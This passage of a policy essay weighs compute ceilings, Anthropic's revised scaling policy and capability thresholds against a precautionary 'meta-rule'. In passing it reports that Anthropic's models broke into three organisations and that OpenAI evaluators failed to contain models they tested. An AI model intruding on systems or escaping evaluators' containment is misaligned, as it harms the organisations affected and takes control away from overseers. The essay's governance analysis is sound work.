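| Yearly improvement | Source | What the ceiling permits after three years, in today's terms | Time until the margin is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 59 months |
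| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 25 months |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 15 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10²⁹ FLOP | 12 months |
| 60 times | MIRI | 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 7 months |

If officials review the ceiling once a year and need three months to change it, they will change it well in time if the improvement is threefold, only just in time if it is sixfold, and too late if it is tenfold. Reviews every six months would be early enough for rates up to about twentyfold. Reviews every three years would be early enough only for the slowest estimate in the table.

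The estimates vary so much partly because developers often don't publish how much computation they use. They also train models to do well on the benchmarks that researchers use to measure progress. Existing studies largely miss improvements in the later stages of training, which have become much more important since reasoning models appeared.

Past algorithmic progress may also be a poor guide to progress under a ceiling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured only about an eightfold gain in very small training runs, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for a decade of progress. Most of the measured gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that switch helps more in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that past gains would have been much smaller if computation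 had not grown. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), capabilities might eventually stagnate if computation stopped growing, though researchers might also get better at using small runs.

A ceiling could therefore erode more slowly than the table suggests, but a single advance could also weaken it suddenly. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Officials should review the ceiling on fixed dates and whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with much less computation than before. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using broad capability tests in this way.

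Officials also need a rule for when the evidence is unclear. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the head of the technical body can lower the ceiling immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. If either withholds approval because the evidence is incomplete, the looser ceiling returns, which conflicts with the meta-rule. It would be better for the ceiling to fall automatically, perhaps by 9% a month to match a threefold yearly improvement, until a review finds good evidence for a different rate.

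The cluster limit has to fall too, from 16 H100s to about six-tenths of one H100 after three years if efficiency improves threefold each year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and check on researchers through interviews and whistleblowers. Barnett agrees that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

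A government could misuse its powers to enforce the ceiling, as it could with a long pause, so the ceiling may fail the self-consistency test. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because it could leave ten people or fewer in control of superintelligence. This may be true, but, as with the dam, comparing total risks cannot make a precaution pass under a version of the principle that any plausible mechanism of harm triggers.

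### Limits that yield to competitors

Anthropic's main argument for weakening its policy is the familiar one that if a company paused alone, less careful competitors would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic adds that the paused company could no longer do safety research at the frontier, so the total risk might be higher than if nobody had paused.

Suppose Anthropic's models contribute 3 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe and its rivals' models contribute 7. If Anthropic pauses, its 3 points disappear, but the 7 may grow as its rivals take over its customers and feel less pressure to be careful. The pause reduces the total only if the rivals' share grows by less than 3 points. Nobody has measured how much it would grow, and a company that earns money by continuing has a reason to overestimate it.

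A limit that can be lifted when a competitor is ahead does not automatically break the meta-rule, because the reason for inaction is then the competitor's lead rather than uncertainty. If Anthropic had good evidence that pausing would increase the total risk, it could continue training without using uncertainty as an excuse.

The wording of the current policy is harder to defend. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead, or strong evidence that its competitors are careful. Companies often keep their strongest models secret, so in many cases Anthropic will have neither. Its uncertainty about competitors then releases it from the commitment, which the meta-rule forbids. It may still choose to pause, as it did with some of its training in August, but the policy does not require it to.

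The October 2024 version handled uncertainty better, although it also had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did not know what its rivals were doing, the strong safeguards stayed in place. Under the new policy, the company starts with weaker commitments and strengthens them only if its competitors strengthen theirs or it is clearly ahead. A limit can therefore account for competition and still satisfy the meta-rule, provided the developer needs evidence to loosen the limit but not to keep it.

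Critics have focused more on trust. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises from AI companies as worthless. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, which can more easily ignore a report that admits a high risk while justifying a release.

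Another objection is that the policy could not restrain the industry even if every company adopted it. If two companies are equally advanced, neither has clear evidence of a lead, so neither has to delay, even if both would prefer a joint delay. They would need a rule that binds them both. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should therefore have pressed harder for regulation. Amodei has since done so in his essays on pacing the frontier.

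Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the revision more favourably as they studied it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. This is a serious fault in any conditional limit that a developer administers itself. Removing the halt is one way to correct it, but outside evaluators could instead decide whether a model has passed the threshold, so that the developer could not avoid the consequences by staying silent.

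The revised policy may also be inconsistent across hazards. It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but Williams and Freund note that it no longer mentions cyber operations and does not explain why. They suggest that Anthropic may think cyberattacks are unlikely to be catastrophic. Anthropic should say what difference between the hazards justifies the omission, since OpenAI has a Critical level for cyber capability and Anthropic's own models have broken into three organisations.

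### The three limits compared

A government could also forbid any model that exceeds a stated level of capability, however much computation its training took. This limit targets the danger more directly, but tests of a finished model would detect a breach only after the model exists. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, and that countries could not prove to one another that they had deleted every copy.

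Testing during training reduces this problem. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after every fourfold increase in *effective computation*, which is computation multiplied by gains in efficiency. A limit in these units does not weaken as efficiency improves, but it is only as accurate as the estimate of efficiency.

| Test | Fixed ceiling on computation | Conditional limit | Capability threshold |
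|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-rule | Passes if the ceiling keeps falling when the rate of improvement is unclear | Passes if the limit stays in force when evidence about safeguards or rivals is missing | Passes if an unclear test result leads to precautions |
| Target and evidence | A rough proxy for danger, but available before training | Evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to the target | Direct evidence of what a model can do, but only during or after training |
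| Self-consistency | Doubtful if enforcement requires control of research and ordinary computers | Passes if it binds rivals too, but doubtful if one developer has to stop for long | Passes if evaluators can contain the models they test, which OpenAI failed to do in July |
| Efficiency | Fails if inspectors can reliably identify harmless runs | Passes if the safeguards meet the target at a lower cost than stopping | Passes if the tests are reliable enough to meet the target |
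| Cross-hazard consistency | Fails when equally dangerous models fall on different sides | Passes if comparable dangers require comparable safeguards | Passes if there are thresholds for all comparable dangers |

A regulator can combine the three. It could use the amount of computation to decide which training runs to inspect, and then test each model at intervals during training. If a test showed a dangerous capability, the developer would have to stop until it had the required safeguards. The threshold for inspection could be quite low, because inspecting a harmless run is much less burdensome than banning it. The regulator would then need to ban only runs so large that a model might become dangerous between one test and the next.
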